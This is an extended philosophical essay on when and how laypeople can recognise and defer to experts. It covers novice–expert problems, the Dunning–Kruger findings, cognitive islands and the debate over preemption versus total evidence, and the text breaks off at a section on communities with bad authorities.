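Suppose the first surgeon has an outstanding record but glanced at this patient's X-ray for ten seconds, or mixed it up with someone else's. He is still an expert on knees, but he has no authority on whether she should have the operation. His credentials and past results won't reveal the problem. She would do better to ask how long he spent on her case, how many patients like her he has treated, and whether he regards hers as a clear case or a close one. He has to help her find out which of his opinions are well founded, since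 she may have no other way to tell.

Keren also sees a tension between using evidence to identify an authority and then believing something on that person's authority. He assumes a preemptive account, on which the authority's view replaces the subject's own reasons. The tension is mild while the patient's evidence is only about the surgeon, such as whether he looked at the right X-ray. It grows if she starts to doubt his authority because his conclusion about her knee seems wrong to her, since that is the kind of reasoning she was supposed to set aside.

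### Can ordinary citizens judge scientists?

Anderson is more optimistic than most philosophers about laypeople's ability to judge which scientists to trust. She argues that someone with a high-school education and access to the web can do so on a question such as climate change. Such a person must assess the scientists' expertise, honesty and willingness to answer critics, and then check whether the trustworthy ones agree. If there is no consensus yet, she recommends suspending judgement.

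She ranks expertise on a scale of eight levels, with laypeople at the bottom, scientists from other fields in the middle, and the leaders of the field at the top. The weight of a person's word rises most steeply at the upper levels, starting with scientists who regularly publish peer-reviewed research in the field. Signs of dishonesty include quoting opponents out of context and repeatedly citing research that doesn't support one's claims. Scientists who refuse to share their data without good reason, or who go to the press before making their case to other experts, fail the test of answering to critics.

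Anderson tested her criteria on global warming, using only what she could reach from the first few results of a web search. Through Wikipedia she found a survey in which 97% of climatologists who actively published on climate change agreed that human activity contributes significantly to warming. She also found the Oregon Petition, which rejected the consensus and claimed 31,072 signatures. Only 3,697 of the signers, about 12%, said they had degrees in atmospheric, environmental or earth sciences, and 1,400 said they had a doctorate in a climate-related subject. When *Scientific American* contacted a random sample of 30 of those 1,400, it found one active researcher.

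This shows that the information was easy to find, at least for a professional philosopher who already knew what to look for. Yet in a 2010 Gallup poll that Anderson cites, only 50% of Americans believed that most scientists thought global warming was occurring, down from 65% in 2006. She attributes this gap between the available information and public belief to misleading news reports, the separation of people with different politics, and a tendency to judge experts by whether their claims fit one's values.

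Anderson reports an experiment by Dan Kahan and colleagues that tested the last of these explanations. The researchers showed participants the photographs and strong academic credentials of supposed authors on climate science, and asked whether each author was a "trustworthy and knowledgeable" expert. They varied whether the author described global warming as a high or a low risk. They also compared participants who favoured equality and community with those who favoured hierarchy and individualism.

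| Participants' values | Accepted the author as an expert when the author called the risk high | Accepted the author as an expert when the author called the risk low |
|---|---|---|
| Equality and community | 89% | 51% |
| Hierarchy and individualism | 23% | 86% |

If the participants had judged by credentials alone, the two figures in each row would have been about the same. Instead, acceptance fell by 38 percentage points in the first group and 63 in the second when the author took the less welcome position. Many participants seem to have checked the author against their own opinions, which is the method Goldman says novices can't use. The experiment suggests that people who know an expert's conclusion find it hard to judge the expert's qualifications separately. It doesn't measure how often laypeople pick the better of two experts, since the authors all had strong credentials and none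 was the correct choice.

The philosopher Johnny Brennan doubts that Anderson's criteria are as easy to use as she thinks. He argues that novices who already hold a mistaken opinion need the criteria most but are the least likely to apply them correctly, partly because cognitive biases make them resist correction. He proposes that novices should also assess themselves the way they assess experts. In Kahan's experiment, for example, a participant might have asked herself whether she would have accepted the same credentials from someone who said the opposite. Brennan describes his optimism about this as reserved, which seems appropriate, because a person has to suspect she is biased before she will look for the bias.

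### Does judging experts require expertise?

Levy makes a more radical objection. He accepts that Goldman's criteria are good and that people use them all the time, but argues that they only let people extend the trust they already have to new people and claims. Someone who trusts mainstream universities will trust a professor who works at one. Someone who distrusts those universities may check credentials just as carefully, but will give weight to different ones. An endorsement therefore helps only if people trust the endorser. Watson cites a British case in which consumers made fairly reasonable estimates of the safety of a genetically modified food until they heard that the government was satisfied it was safe, and their confidence then fell sharply.

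Levy argues that people can't find out whether their existing trust is justified without the expertise they lack. His best example is independence. Critics of climate science often admit that most climate scientists agree but dismiss the agreement as groupthink. A novice can't refute them by showing that the scientists work independently, because scientists rely on each other. Co-authors usually can't repeat each other's work, and a biologist accepts the theory of evolution partly on trust. The right amount of dependence varies from field to field, and only someone who knows the field can judge whether its scientists depend on each other too much. Outsiders can easily get this wrong. Watson recalls that many people saw misconduct in normal scientific behaviour when emails from climate researchers at the University of East Anglia became public.

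Levy compares novices who try to settle such disputes with *epistemic trespassers*, experts who judge questions outside their field. Philosophers generally regard trespassers as unreliable. If a good physicist is unreliable about epidemics, Levy sees no reason to expect more from someone with no scientific training.

Levy mentions a possible reply in a footnote. Choosing between two answers may take less expertise than working one out from scratch, because the person choosing can build on what the experts agree about. Suppose both surgeons say that the operation makes sense only if the cartilage has worn away completely, and they disagree only about whether the X-ray shows this. The patient can then take the X-ray to a radiologist and ask that one question, instead of deciding between two theories of how to treat knees.

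The reply works well in this case because neither surgeon disputes the radiologist's competence, though she still has to trust the radiologist. It works much less well if the two sides disagree about what would settle the matter. People who deny global warming often claim that scientists have manipulated the temperature records, and a novice who wants to judge that claim needs to know how scientists compile them. Levy's argument is therefore strongest for long-running public controversies, in which at least one side has an interest in disputing everything, and weaker for a disagreement between two honest surgeons.

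Levy may also underestimate how much people could improve by using the criteria more consistently. The participants in Kahan's experiment could have judged each author's credentials before reading the author's conclusion, without having to trust any new institution. Levy could answer that a conclusion is evidence about its author if sources the reader trusts have already settled the question. That would be reasonable for people with good sources, but the same reasoning would mislead people with bad ones.

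Grundmann accepts that expert agreement can't be the starting point, because a layperson has to know who the experts are before she can see whether they agree. He suggests that she start by presuming that science, when it works properly, selects competent people through training, open competition and criticism. She should drop the presumption if she learns that a field has stopped working in this way, as genetics did in the Soviet Union under Trofim Lysenko. This is extending trust, as Levy would call it, but Grundmann gives a reason for the trust that a layperson can understand. It is less certain that she can tell when a field has gone wrong, and Grundmann expects she may need journalists to tell her.

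Levy would rather change the signals that novices rely on than teach novices to read them better. He notes that when towns grew too large for buyers to know every seller, societies developed trade associations and other ways to vouch for strangers, and he thinks we need to do the same for sources of information. Watson recommends that novices build relationships of trust with experts in neighbouring fields, who can often judge what a novice can't. A physiotherapist who has treated many of the two surgeons' patients, for example, may know that one of them operates too readily. If the patient doesn't know anyone like that, Watson thinks she may have to suspend judgement about who is right, though she will still have to decide what to do about her knee.

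## When the subject can judge neither the reasons nor the source

The patient with the painful knee meets a man who calls himself a surgeon and says that a course of injections will regrow her cartilage. She can't judge the claim, and she doesn't know anyone who could tell her about him. The less she knows about knees, the more reason she has to defer to him if he is a real surgeon, but the harder it is for her to tell whether he is one.

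A simple model shows how these two effects oppose each other. Suppose a real authority answers 95% of yes-or-no questions correctly, while an impostor guesses and is right half the time. The subject can test them only by comparing their answers with her own, and all three make mistakes independently. She and a candidate agree whenever both are right or both are wrong.

| Subject's own accuracy | What she gains by deferring to the authority | How often the authority agrees with her | How often the impostor agrees with her |
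|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5 points | 86% | 50% |
| 70% | 25 points | 68% | 50% |
| 50% | 45 points | 50% | 50% |
| 30% | 65 points | 32% | 50% |

If the subject's accuracy is *s* and the two candidates' accuracies are *a* and *b*, their rates of agreement with her differ by (2*s* − 1)(*a* − *b*). A subject who is right 90% of the time will soon see which candidate is better. One who is right half the time will learn nothing, however many questions she asks. One who is right only 30% of the time, perhaps because of a misconception, will prefer the impostor.

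In the table, the gap widens because the subject gets worse. If the authority gets better instead, he becomes easier to recognise. A subject who is right 70% of the time agrees with an 80% authority on 62% of questions and with a 95% authority on 68%. So a wide gap is dangerous mainly when it comes from the subject's low competence. Even a fairly competent subject will struggle to rank the people at the top, though, since she would agree with a perfect authority on 70% of questions, only two percentage points more than with the 95% authority.

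The model also assumes that the subject can't test the candidates in any other way, which is false for many wide gaps. Nguyen, in *Cognitive Islands and Runaway Echo Chambers*, points out that anyone can test a supposed expert axe-thrower by handing him an axe and pointing at a target. Kruger and Dunning (1999), in *Unskilled and Unaware of It*, doubt that many of their readers would take on Michael Jordan at basketball. They add that most people know they can't translate Slovenian proverbs, because people need some minimum of knowledge to imagine that their answers are right. But knowing that they need a translator doesn't help them tell whether the translator is making the proverb up.

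### Plato's argument that only a doctor can recognise a doctor

Plato's *Charmides* contains an early version of the problem. Socrates and Critias discuss a supposed "science of science", which would let a person recognize who has knowledge and who lacks it without knowing any particular subject. Socrates asks whether someone with this ability could tell a real doctor from a false one.

Socrates argues that medicine differs from other kinds of knowledge because it is about health and disease. Testing a doctor therefore means finding out whether he speaks truly about health and disease and whether he treats his patients rightly, and nobody can do either without knowing medicine. So only a doctor can expose a false doctor. Someone with a general science of science but no medical knowledge could discover at most that the man knows something or other.

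Socrates sees that people lose a great deal if this is right. If they could recognise who knew what, they could leave every task to those who understood it. In the community he imagines, nobody could pose as a pilot, doctor or general undetected, and people would have better health, safer voyages and better shoes.

The argument has two weak premises. The first is that testing a doctor requires testing his medical statements and treatments. Goldman's juror, who checks an eyewitness's eyesight without having seen the crime, is a counterexample. The second is that outsiders can't judge what a doctor does. A patient may not know whether a doctor set her broken arm correctly, but she will know whether she can use it. Socrates also talks as if people either know medicine or don't, but a nurse knows enough to expose many false doctors.

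In another respect, Socrates concedes too much. A doctor can use his own medical opinions to test a stranger only if those opinions are correct. Two quacks who learned from the same quack would each pass the other's test, and each would think he had checked the other's knowledge.

### Cognitive islands

Plato's argument works best for fields whose results outsiders can't see. Nguyen calls a field a *cognitive island* if people need expertise in it to evaluate its experts. Such a field is *subtle*, meaning it has no test of expertise whose results an average adult can understand, and *isolated*, meaning it has no links to another field with such a test.

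Nguyen can barely understand what an individual aeronautical engineer says, but he knows that planes rarely crash, so he trusts the profession as a whole and therefore its licences. Particle physics is hard to understand, but nuclear engineers rely on it, and anyone can see that reactors and bombs work. Kitcher calls this kind of inference from one field to another *indirect calibration*.

Nguyen thinks morality and the arts are the most likely islands. A person with bad moral judgement won't recognise good moral advice, and no other field seems to depend on moral experts getting things right. He also describes near-islands, or "cognitive swamps", where tests exist but are hard for outsiders to find or understand. High finance before the mortgage crash may have been one.

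These categories fit individual questions better than whole fields. Nguyen counts number theory as subtle because he can't tell a good proof from mechanically generated garbage. But outsiders can easily check some of its answers, such as the factors of 8,051.

The philosopher Michael Cholbi argued that only people who aren't moral experts need moral advice, and that these people can't identify an expert. Nguyen replies that this leaves out everyone between those who can't identify an expert and the experts themselves. In one of his examples, a teacher has to decide today whether to report a student for plagiarism. His friend Samantha reaches in moments the moral conclusions that take him a month, and they almost always agree in the end. He can sensibly defer to her because he is a competent, though slower, judge.

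It is harder to see how the subject could recognise someone as better than himself. If he only compares answers, every disagreement will look like the other person's mistake. Nguyen proposes looking at how the two come to agree. His example is an academic adviser, Scott, who keeps raising arguments that his student hadn't considered. The student usually decides they are better than his own and changes his mind. If this happens often and always in the same direction, the student has good reason to think Scott is the better judge. The method works because recognising a good argument is often easier than inventing one. But it depends on the student's judgement of arguments, and if that is poor, a clever fraud could impress him in the same way.

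Nguyen therefore worries most about people whose judgement is badly wrong to begin with. They choose advisers who seem wise to them, and the advisers confirm their errors and add new ones. A racist, for example, will choose more fanatical racists. Nguyen calls this a *runaway echo chamber*. It can form without laziness or bad faith, because the person may be seeking advice and checking his opinions as conscientiously as anyone else. The bottom row of the table likewise shows that the impostor looks like the better authority to someone who is usually wrong.

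Islands also make public disputes harder to settle. Nguyen takes this point from the philosopher Sarah McGrath, who observes that there is no moral equivalent of an eye test. People with different moral views will choose different experts, so they can't resolve their disagreement by asking experts.

Nguyen offers little advice for this situation. He considers a proposal that people should stop filtering their sources and let everyone influence them. In Bert Baumgaertner's computer models, this helped only if confident people tended to be right. Otherwise it spread whichever beliefs people held most stubbornly. Nguyen doubts that anyone could set aside their own judgement so completely, and concludes that runaway echo chambers are inevitable on cognitive islands.

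"Inevitable" seems too strong a word for most people's situation. In the model, anyone who is right more often than not will tend to choose the better adviser. Nguyen himself describes a man who is morally perceptive in general but often gives unintended offence about race. The man can find a good adviser on race by looking for someone who judges well on the matters he does understand. The trap catches only people who are wrong about most things, though they will feel as sure of their advisers as everyone else does.

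### Whether people recognise better work than their own

Kruger and Dunning tested whether people who are bad at something are also bad at judging how well others do it. They gave 84 Cornell undergraduates a 20-question grammar test. On average, the students in the bottom quarter did better than about 10% of the group but thought they had done better than 61%.

Four to six weeks later, the researchers brought back the 17 students from the bottom quarter and 19 from the top quarter. Each student graded five classmates' tests, knowing that the five reflected the range of scores in the whole group. The correlation between the grades they gave and the real scores averaged 0.66 for the top students and 0.37 for the bottom students, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation. The bottom students' grades were off by about 3.5 questions per test, compared with 1.8 for the top students.

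All the students then reviewed their own tests and estimated again how they had done. The top students raised their estimates from about the 70th percentile to the 80th, closer to their actual position at the 89th. The bottom students didn't lower theirs, even though they had just seen several tests better than their own. Their estimates went from the 61st percentile to the 65th, a change small enough to be chance.

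The experiment was small, and each student graded only five tests. Its results also support a much weaker conclusion than Plato's, since a correlation of 0.37 means that the weak students could partly tell good work from bad. *The Dunning–Kruger Effect* (Dunning, 2011) describes a similar result with medical students who watched videotapes of their classmates interviewing patients. The best students then raised their opinions of their own interviews, which brought them closer to their supervisors' opinions, while the worst students' opinions of their own interviews didn't change.

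Dunning also shows how a mistake can keep people from noticing it. Some children work out 33 − 17 as 24, because in each column they take the smaller digit from the larger. A child who does this will mark a classmate's correct answer, 16, as wrong, and may well conclude that the classmate is bad at subtraction. Adults can also miss their own mistakes. On a test of ten logic problems, 28 people used the right rule every time, got all ten right and thought on average that they had got 8.9. Eight people used the same wrong rule every time and got none right, but thought on average that they had got 8.3.

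Dunning went on to study failures to recognise superior knowledge, partly with Jeremy Cone. His later review, *On Identifying Human Capital* (2015), concludes that organisations have trouble recognising their most expert members and that people in them often fail to pick out the best advice. He adds that following the majority can mislead when too few people can see which idea is best.

People seem willing to admit their ignorance once someone shows it to them. In an experiment by Deanna Caputo and Dunning, participants looked for words in a grid of letters. When they rated their own performance, they didn't account for the words they had missed until the researchers told them how many there were. This correction is easy to accept, because anyone can see the word "knife" in the grid once someone points to it. But if the surgeon tells the patient that she has overlooked something in the X-ray,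 she can believe him only if she trusts him.

People are corrected less often in everyday life than in a laboratory. Kruger and Dunning note that people seldom hear criticism of their abilities, partly because others are being polite. Nguyen suggests that people with perceptive friends can take their friends' silence as a sign that they haven't done anything wrong, but this would be a mistake if the friends were only being polite.

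### How much of the effect is a statistical artefact

Critics argue that much of the pattern comes from the way researchers compare people's estimates with their scores. Fortune (2023) discusses results in which the lowest-scoring quarter of students thought they had beaten 62% of the test-takers, and the highest-scoring quarter thought 68%. The lowest quarter of any group beats only 12.5% of it on average, so these students overestimated themselves by 49.5 percentage points.

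But if every student guessed 65%, the bottom quarter would overestimate by 52.5 points and the top quarter would underestimate by 22.5, even though the weak students knew no less about their own performance than the strong ones did. Luck exaggerates the pattern further, because the lowest scorers on any test include some people who are better than their scores, and their opinions of themselves may be less inflated than they look.

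Kruger and Dunning had anticipated part of this objection and ran an experiment to answer it. They gave 140 students ten logic problems, then taught a randomly chosen half to solve such problems while the others did an unrelated task. All the students then went back through their own answers and said which were right. In the bottom quarter, the trained students judged an average of 9.3 of their ten answers correctly, and the untrained students 3.5. The trained students had thought they solved 5.3 problems before the lesson, but afterwards they lowered their estimate to 1.0, which was close to the truth. The untrained students raised theirs from 5.8 to 6.3.

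A lesson changed students' opinion of a test they had already taken, which neither luck nor uniform guessing can explain. At least for these puzzles, the students' lack of skill was hiding their mistakes from them. But logic puzzles have a single correct rule that people can learn in minutes, so the experiment can't show how much of the pattern is due to lack of skill in other fields.

Ehrlinger, Johnson and colleagues found in *Why the Unskilled Are Unaware* that poor performers still overestimated themselves in real-world settings and when they had incentives to be accurate. Dunning reports a calculation from the same research showing that their mistake was about their own work. The bottom performers overestimated their percentile by 45 points. Knowing their own true scores would have reduced the error to 15 points, while knowing only how well the average person did would have increased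 it to 50.

Other evidence suggests that ignorance is only part of the explanation. The competitive bridge players in *Unskilled and optimistic* (2013) knew how good they were compared with one another and remembered their past results without bias. The weaker players still overestimated how well they would do, even though they learned after every session how accurate their predictions had been.

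The dispute is still open, and Greenberg and Cobeta (2024) revisited in *Study Report* whether the effect is real. The grading experiment matters more for choosing an authority than the famous self-ratings do. The critics' argument is about how people rank themselves, and it doesn't explain why weak students graded other people's tests less accurately. The small sample of 36 students is a better reason for caution about that result. Even if every student had just guessed 65%, the weakest would still not have known how much they needed someone else's judgement.

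### Trusting without being able to tell

Philosophers have proposed several ways for someone in the patient's position to respond, and each has a different drawback if the man who offered the injections is a fraud with a forged certificate.

Hardwig accepts that the patient's trust would be blind, but he thinks she can still gain knowledge by trusting a real surgeon. As Levy notes, this implies that people who trust the right expert are lucky. She may still do better to trust blindly than to rely on her own opinion about cartilage. But Hardwig's view gives her no basis for choosing between the surgeon and the fraud. If she believes the fraud, she has lost her money and perhaps some months of useful treatment, even though she has reasoned no worse than a patient who believes a surgeon.

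The philosophers Tyler Burge and Richard Foley say that a person doesn't need special reasons to believe what others tell her. Burge holds that she may accept any statement she understands unless she has stronger reasons not to. Foley thinks it reasonable to let other people's opinions influence us even if we have no particular evidence that those people are reliable. Without a default like this, it is hard to explain how children learn anything from adults. Goldman suggests another explanation: small children can see that adults mostly talk about things in front of them, such as a furry cat. That may be a good reason to believe people about things the listener can see, but it is a much weaker reason to believe a stranger about something she can't see, such as cartilage.

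A default of this kind gives way when the listener learns something that counts against the speaker. In Goldman's example, a man sits in a parked car with his eyes closed and hears someone describe the passing traffic. He has reason to believe the descriptions until he opens his eyes and sees that the speaker is wearing a blindfold. The knee patient may never notice any such evidence. A doctor would know at once that the injections couldn't do what the man promises, but the patient doesn't, so she remains entitled to believe him. The default therefore gives people the least protection on the subjects they know least about. It also fails if a real surgeon contradicts the fraud, as Goldman points out, because the patient can't be entitled to believe both.

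She could suspend judgement instead. This would protect her from the fraud, but she would lose the benefit of any real surgeon she met. Whether that is worth it depends on how common frauds are, how much harm they do, and how dangerous it is to wait. Suppose that real authorities are right 95% of the time and that frauds, who profit from wrong answers, are right only 20% of the time. A person who picks one of them at random will do better than by tossing a coin as long as fewer than 60% of the candidates are frauds. A patient with a sore knee can usually wait, but a patient with appendicitis could die while she is making up her mind.

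Levy's answer is to rely on institutions that make trustworthy people easier to find. A public register of surgeons would let the patient discover that the man's certificate is forged. A hospital that records the results of thousands of operations can also detect a bad surgeon whom no single patient could have identified. The patient would still have to trust the register and the hospital, but many other people, including other doctors, can notice if these fail.

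A fraud who gets onto the register is more dangerous than one who stays off it, because patients stop looking for warning signs. Levy also warns that such arrangements can give governments and companies too much power. The arrangements work best in fields like surgery, where outsiders can see at least some of the results. On a cognitive island, nobody could check the registrars, so an official register of moral experts would show people only whom the registrars agreed with.

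## Deference as replacing one's own reasons

Suppose the patient with the painful knee has checked her surgeon as well as she can and is satisfied that he knows far more about knees than she does. He recommends the operation, but she still has her own reasons to doubt it. Her knee hurts less now that she has changed jobs, and a neighbour got better with exercise. Philosophers who defend preemption think the surgeon's judgement should replace these reasons. Others hold the *total evidence view*, on which she should weigh his opinion, perhaps very heavily, along with all her other evidence.

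### Authority as a service

Preemption comes from Raz's work on political authority. His *service conception* holds that authorities exist to help people act on reasons they already have. A driver coming to a bend has reasons to stay on the road and reasons to get home soon. A highway engineer who has measured the bend knows better than she does what speed those reasons support. If she will follow her own reasons better by keeping to the engineer's limit than by judging the bend herself, the limit has authority over her. Raz called this the *normal justification thesis* because he thought it described the normal way to show that one person has authority over another.

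The limit then replaces the reasons behind it. The engineer has already allowed for the sharpness of the bend, so a driver who goes ten miles per hour below the limit because the bend is sharp counts the same reason twice.

On this account, authority depends on the knowledge gap between two particular people. A rally driver who practises on the road every week may judge a bend better than the engineer who set its speed limit. The engineer's knowledge would then not justify deference from her, though she might have other reasons to obey the limit.

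### From action to belief

The philosopher Linda Zagzebski applied Raz's account to belief in her 2012 book *Epistemic Authority*. In *Epistemic Authority and Its Critics*, Zagzebski (2014) summarises two ways to justify treating someone as an authority. The subject may judge that she is more likely to reach the truth and avoid error if she believes what the authority believes than if she works the question out herself. Or she may judge that a belief she takes from the authority is more likely to survive her later reflection than one she works out herself. In both cases she must judge conscientiously, using her faculties as well as she can to reach the truth. Zagzebski includes the test of reflection because people can't step outside their own minds to compare a belief with the facts. Their only sign that a belief is true is that it holds up as they keep thinking and learning.

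If the surgeon meets either condition, then under Zagzebski's preemption thesis the patient should let the surgeon's belief replace her other reasons, though she doesn't have to forget them. Lackey (2018), in *Experts and Peer Disagreement*, explains this with Zagzebski's example of a driver who stops at a red light because the law requires it. The driver still knows that she is in a hurry and that a ticket would be expensive, but neither fact plays any part in her decision.

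In *Zagzebski on Authority and Preemption in the Domain of Belief*, Keren accepts preemption but thinks belief differs from action in ways that Zagzebski overlooks. A government can create a reason to act by making a rule, since nobody needs to drive on the left until the law requires it. A surgeon can only pass on whatever good reasons he has to believe that the cartilage has worn away, and if he has none, his word is misleading.

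Keren concludes that being a better source than the subject is not enough to make someone an authority. He imagines that Al is very likely to get a certain question wrong, and that Sue, a second-year student, is slightly less likely to. Al would do better by believing Sue than by trusting himself, but he still should not believe her. If a question has ten possible answers, a person who is right 30% of the time is a better guide than one who is right 20% of the time, but a sensible listener would believe neither. Zagzebski had noticed the problem, but Keren complains that she doesn't say what more an authority needs. He proposes that the subject must have grounds for thinking that the authority has good reasons.

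### The track record argument

The main argument for preemption is about accuracy. Raz imagines a person deciding whether to sell some shares. He knows that a financial expert makes better decisions than he does, and he knows nothing else that would help. He could make up his own mind first and then, if the expert disagrees, give her answer some extra weight. He would then sometimes adopt her answer, making mistakes at her rate, and sometimes keep his own, making mistakes at his own higher rate, so he can match her record only by following her every time.

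Suppose she is right in 80 decisions out of 100, he is right in 60, and they make their mistakes independently.

| | Expert right | Expert wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Investor right | 48 | 12 |
| Investor wrong | 32 | 8 |

They disagree 44 times, and she is right in 32 of those cases. If he always follows her, he gets 80 decisions right. Now suppose he overrules her in the quarter of their disagreements where his own reasons feel strong, and that this feeling is unrelated to who is right. He will overrule her 11 times, correctly in 3 cases and wrongly in 8, and get 75 decisions right. That is much better than the 60 he would get right alone, but he would do better still by ignoring his own reasons and always following her.

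Zagzebski supports the argument with experiments in which people and rats had to predict whether a light would flash green or red. If the light is green 75% of the time, rats choose green every time and are right 75% of the time. People choose green only about 75% of the time, so they are right about 62.5% of the time if the flashes follow no pattern. But people do worse here because their reasons for sometimes choosing red are worthless, whereas a patient's reasons for doubting a surgeon may have some value.

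Lackey uses this gap in the argument. She suggests following the authority except when one is certain that it is wrong or when its claim is highly doubtful, and she thinks this would produce a better record than always following it. She is right if the subject's certainty is a good enough signal. The investor gains by overruling the expert only if he is right more than half the time when he does so. He would therefore have to be more than 2⅔ times as likely to feel certain in disagreements where he is right as in those where he is wrong. If the expert were right 95% of the time, he would have to be almost thirteen times as likely. As the knowledge gap widens, a subject needs a much better sense of when to trust herself.

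Grundmann, in *Facing Epistemic Authorities*, doubts that laypeople have such a sense. Drawing on Dunning's work, he says that people feel confident when they can state reasons, the answer comes to them easily, and it fits what they already believe. A person who knows little about a subject can meet all three conditions and still be wrong, because she hasn't heard of the most important reasons, finds the answer easy only because she has heard it often, or started from false beliefs. Grundmann admits that it is an empirical question whether Lackey's exceptions would improve anyone's record. The answer surely varies with the claim. A patient who is certain that the surgeon has marked the wrong knee is far more likely to be right than one who is certain that the surgeon has misread the X-ray.

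Lackey also argues that a subject could follow the authority every time without replacing any reasons, by giving the authority's opinion so much weight that it always prevails. Grundmann calls this ad hoc because the weight should reflect how much more trustworthy the authority is. He adds that a fair weight will sometimes let a layperson's strong opinion outweigh an expert's hesitant one. But if the weights are fair, that may be the correct result. Grundmann's reply works only if following the expert is better even in those cases, which the track record argument was supposed to show.

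### The option of not deciding

Keren rejects the track record argument for a different reason. An investor has to sell the shares or keep them, but someone deciding what to believe can also suspend judgement. If the investor only wanted true beliefs about the same 100 questions, he would get 80 true and 20 false ones by always believing the expert. If he suspended judgement whenever he disagreed with the expert, he would have 48 true beliefs, 8 false ones and no opinion on the other 44 questions. Suspending judgement is the better policy for him if a false belief is more than 2⅔ times as bad as a true one is good.

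Zagzebski replies that the authority can also suspend judgement, and that the subject will do best by following her when she does. This helps with questions on which the authority has doubts, but not when she is confident and unaware that a fairly good judge disagrees with her. Zagzebski also accepts that people who care more about avoiding falsehood than about believing truths may reasonably suspend judgement more often. Her argument is therefore strongest when people have to choose, as the patient eventually must about the operation.

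Keren defends preemption by appealing to trust instead. Parents who install cameras just in case don't really trust the babysitter. In the same way, he argues, someone who weighs all the other evidence just in case doesn't really trust the speaker. Jäger answers that trust comes in degrees, and that people can be less vigilant without giving up vigilance completely. Keren's point also leaves open when it is reasonable to trust somebody that much.

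### Grundmann's narrower version

Grundmann has an argument for preemption that doesn't depend on anyone's track record. In his example, Bryan is brilliant at mental arithmetic. Someone asks him for the sum of 175,998 and 22,453, and within seconds he says 198,451. If a listener then does the sum in her head and gets the same answer, her work has changed nothing. If she gets a different one, she has probably made a mistake. Grundmann concludes that she shouldn't use her own calculation to decide what the answer is.

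He thinks laypeople are usually in this position with experts. The patient has reason to believe that the surgeon reasons well about knees and has already considered all her evidence about them. So if she adds her own reasons to his verdict and reaches a different conclusion, she has probably reasoned badly. The surgeon's verdict makes her reasons unusable rather than outweighing them, just as Fred can't use his impression that the widgets are red once he learns about the red lighting. Philosophers call such information *higher-order evidence*, because it is about how well someone has reasoned and not directly about the question.

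This argument supports preemption only of reasons within the surgeon's field, so the patient can still use logic, findings from other fields and the opinions of other experts. Grundmann adds that preemption applies only if the patient has no reason to think that she has relevant evidence the surgeon lacks, that his judgement rests on matters outside his field, or that the evidence allows more than one reasonable answer.

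These conditions rule out more deference than they seem to. The surgeon's claims that the cartilage has worn away and that the operation usually relieves the pain can preempt the patient's own reasons. His recommendation to have the operation can't do so by itself, because whether she should have it also depends on how much risk she is willing to take to walk in the hills again. A claim that she isn't in pain couldn't preempt her reasons either, even if a brain scan supported it, because she has a better way of finding out whether she is.

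The conditions also limit preemption between people who are nearly equal. One critic asked Grundmann to imagine that one of two leading moral philosophers, Bernard Williams and Philippa Foot, was slightly more reliable than the other. If the less reliable one deferred, a valuable debate would end. Grundmann replies that experts can expect each other to have arguments and evidence they haven't yet shared, so neither could preempt the other's reasons. If they had shared everything and could tell which of them was more reliable, he thinks the less reliable one should defer. That is hard to accept if the difference is tiny, but two philosophers would rarely be able to know that it exists.

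In *Expert Authority and the Limits of Critical Thinking* (2026), Grundmann develops the argument from higher-order evidence into a general theory of how experts' testimony can make laypeople's reasoning unusable. He answers the ten most common objections to preemption, explains how much intellectual independence it leaves to laypeople, and applies the theory to the role of experts in politics and to conspiracy thinking. Hexsel likewise defends a restricted version of preemption and the argument that Grundmann first developed with Jan Constantin.

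### Reasons the authority has not heard

An authority may not know everything the subject knows. Jäger's example is Bocheński, a trainee pilot whose instructor rejected his route without saying why. Jäger thinks the story suggests that the instructor hadn't considered Bocheński's reasons and that those reasons were good. Bocheński eventually did as he was told.

Constantin and Grundmann reply, as they do about the comet, that a question leaves the authority's domain once the subject can answer it just as well. Jäger objects that the astronomer would then lose her authority by being proved right. The reply also doesn't fit Bocheński's case. His method of planning a route wasn't as good as the instructor's, but he may simply have thought of something the instructor had overlooked.

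Grundmann's condition about unshared evidence deals with this better, because it lets the subject keep any reason she thinks the authority hasn't considered. But she may not know what he has considered. Grundmann thinks an authority only needs to have taken account of the relevant types of evidence, not every detail of each layperson's situation. This may be enough for a physicist, who has long since heard the common objections to relativity, but not for the surgeon. He knows that knee pain can depend on a person's work, but he doesn't know that this patient has changed jobs.

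She should therefore tell him about the new job before she defers. If he takes it into account and still recommends the operation, she no longer needs to weigh that reason herself. On Grundmann's version, then, preemption often has to come after some dialogue, at least when the subject holds part of the evidence. The authority's response also matters. Popowicz told his dermatologist about the mattress, but the doctor's reply, "Perhaps", gave him little sign that the doctor had thought about it.

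### When the subject already agrees

Preemption also applies when the authority agrees with the subject, and here it can seem wasteful. According to Jäger, the philosopher Katherine Dormandy argues that two reasons support a belief better than one. Let *p* be the claim, *a* the fact that the authority believes it, and *r* another reason in its favour. If *a* and *r* are consistent and logically independent, and neither makes the other less likely, Dormandy holds that

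P(*p* | *a* and *r*) > P(*p* | *a*).

Defenders of preemption answer that the authority has probably based its belief partly on *r*, so a subject who adds *r* counts *r* twice.

Both sides can be right, depending on what the authority says. Suppose that before anyone examines the patient, the operation is as likely to help as not. A bad X-ray multiplies the odds that it will help by 4, and a good one divides them by 4. Morning stiffness doubles the odds, and having none halves them. The patient has a bad X-ray and morning stiffness, so the surgeon puts the odds at 8 to 1, a probability of about 89%.

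If he says only "I'd operate", she learns less than he knows. He would have said the same to a patient with a bad X-ray and no stiffness, so his recommendation supports odds of only 4 to 1, or 80%. It doesn't reveal how much her stiffness mattered, so she can add the stiffness and reach 89%, even though he has already considered it. But if he says "I'm 89% sure", his figure includes the stiffness, and adding it again would wrongly take her to 94%. Dormandy's conditions don't exclude this second case, so her argument works for bare verdicts but fails when the authority reports its confidence after weighing everything.

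Jäger suggests another way agreement can help. A subject who learns that the authority relied on *r* learns that *r* was a good reason. This may help the patient judge her other knee one day, but it doesn't make this operation more likely to succeed than the surgeon thinks.

Grundmann gives a different reason for preferring the expert's word even when the layperson agrees. The layperson may have reached the right answer by luck, so it is safer for her to base her belief on the expert's judgement. Jäger worries that people with good reasons would then have to stop basing their beliefs on those reasons. Some philosophers also doubt that anyone can keep a good reason in mind and not use it. Zagzebski accepts that the psychology of preemption needs closer study, and adds that if obeying an authority requires preemption and people can't preempt, then nobody can obey an authority.

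### Communities with bad authorities

Lackey argues that preemption would make the beliefs of cults and terrorist groups rational. Someone who grew up among white supremacists may conscientiously judge that her group's teachings will survive her reflection, because the group supplied most of the beliefs she reflects with. The more isolated the group, the more easily its teachings pass Zagzebski's test.

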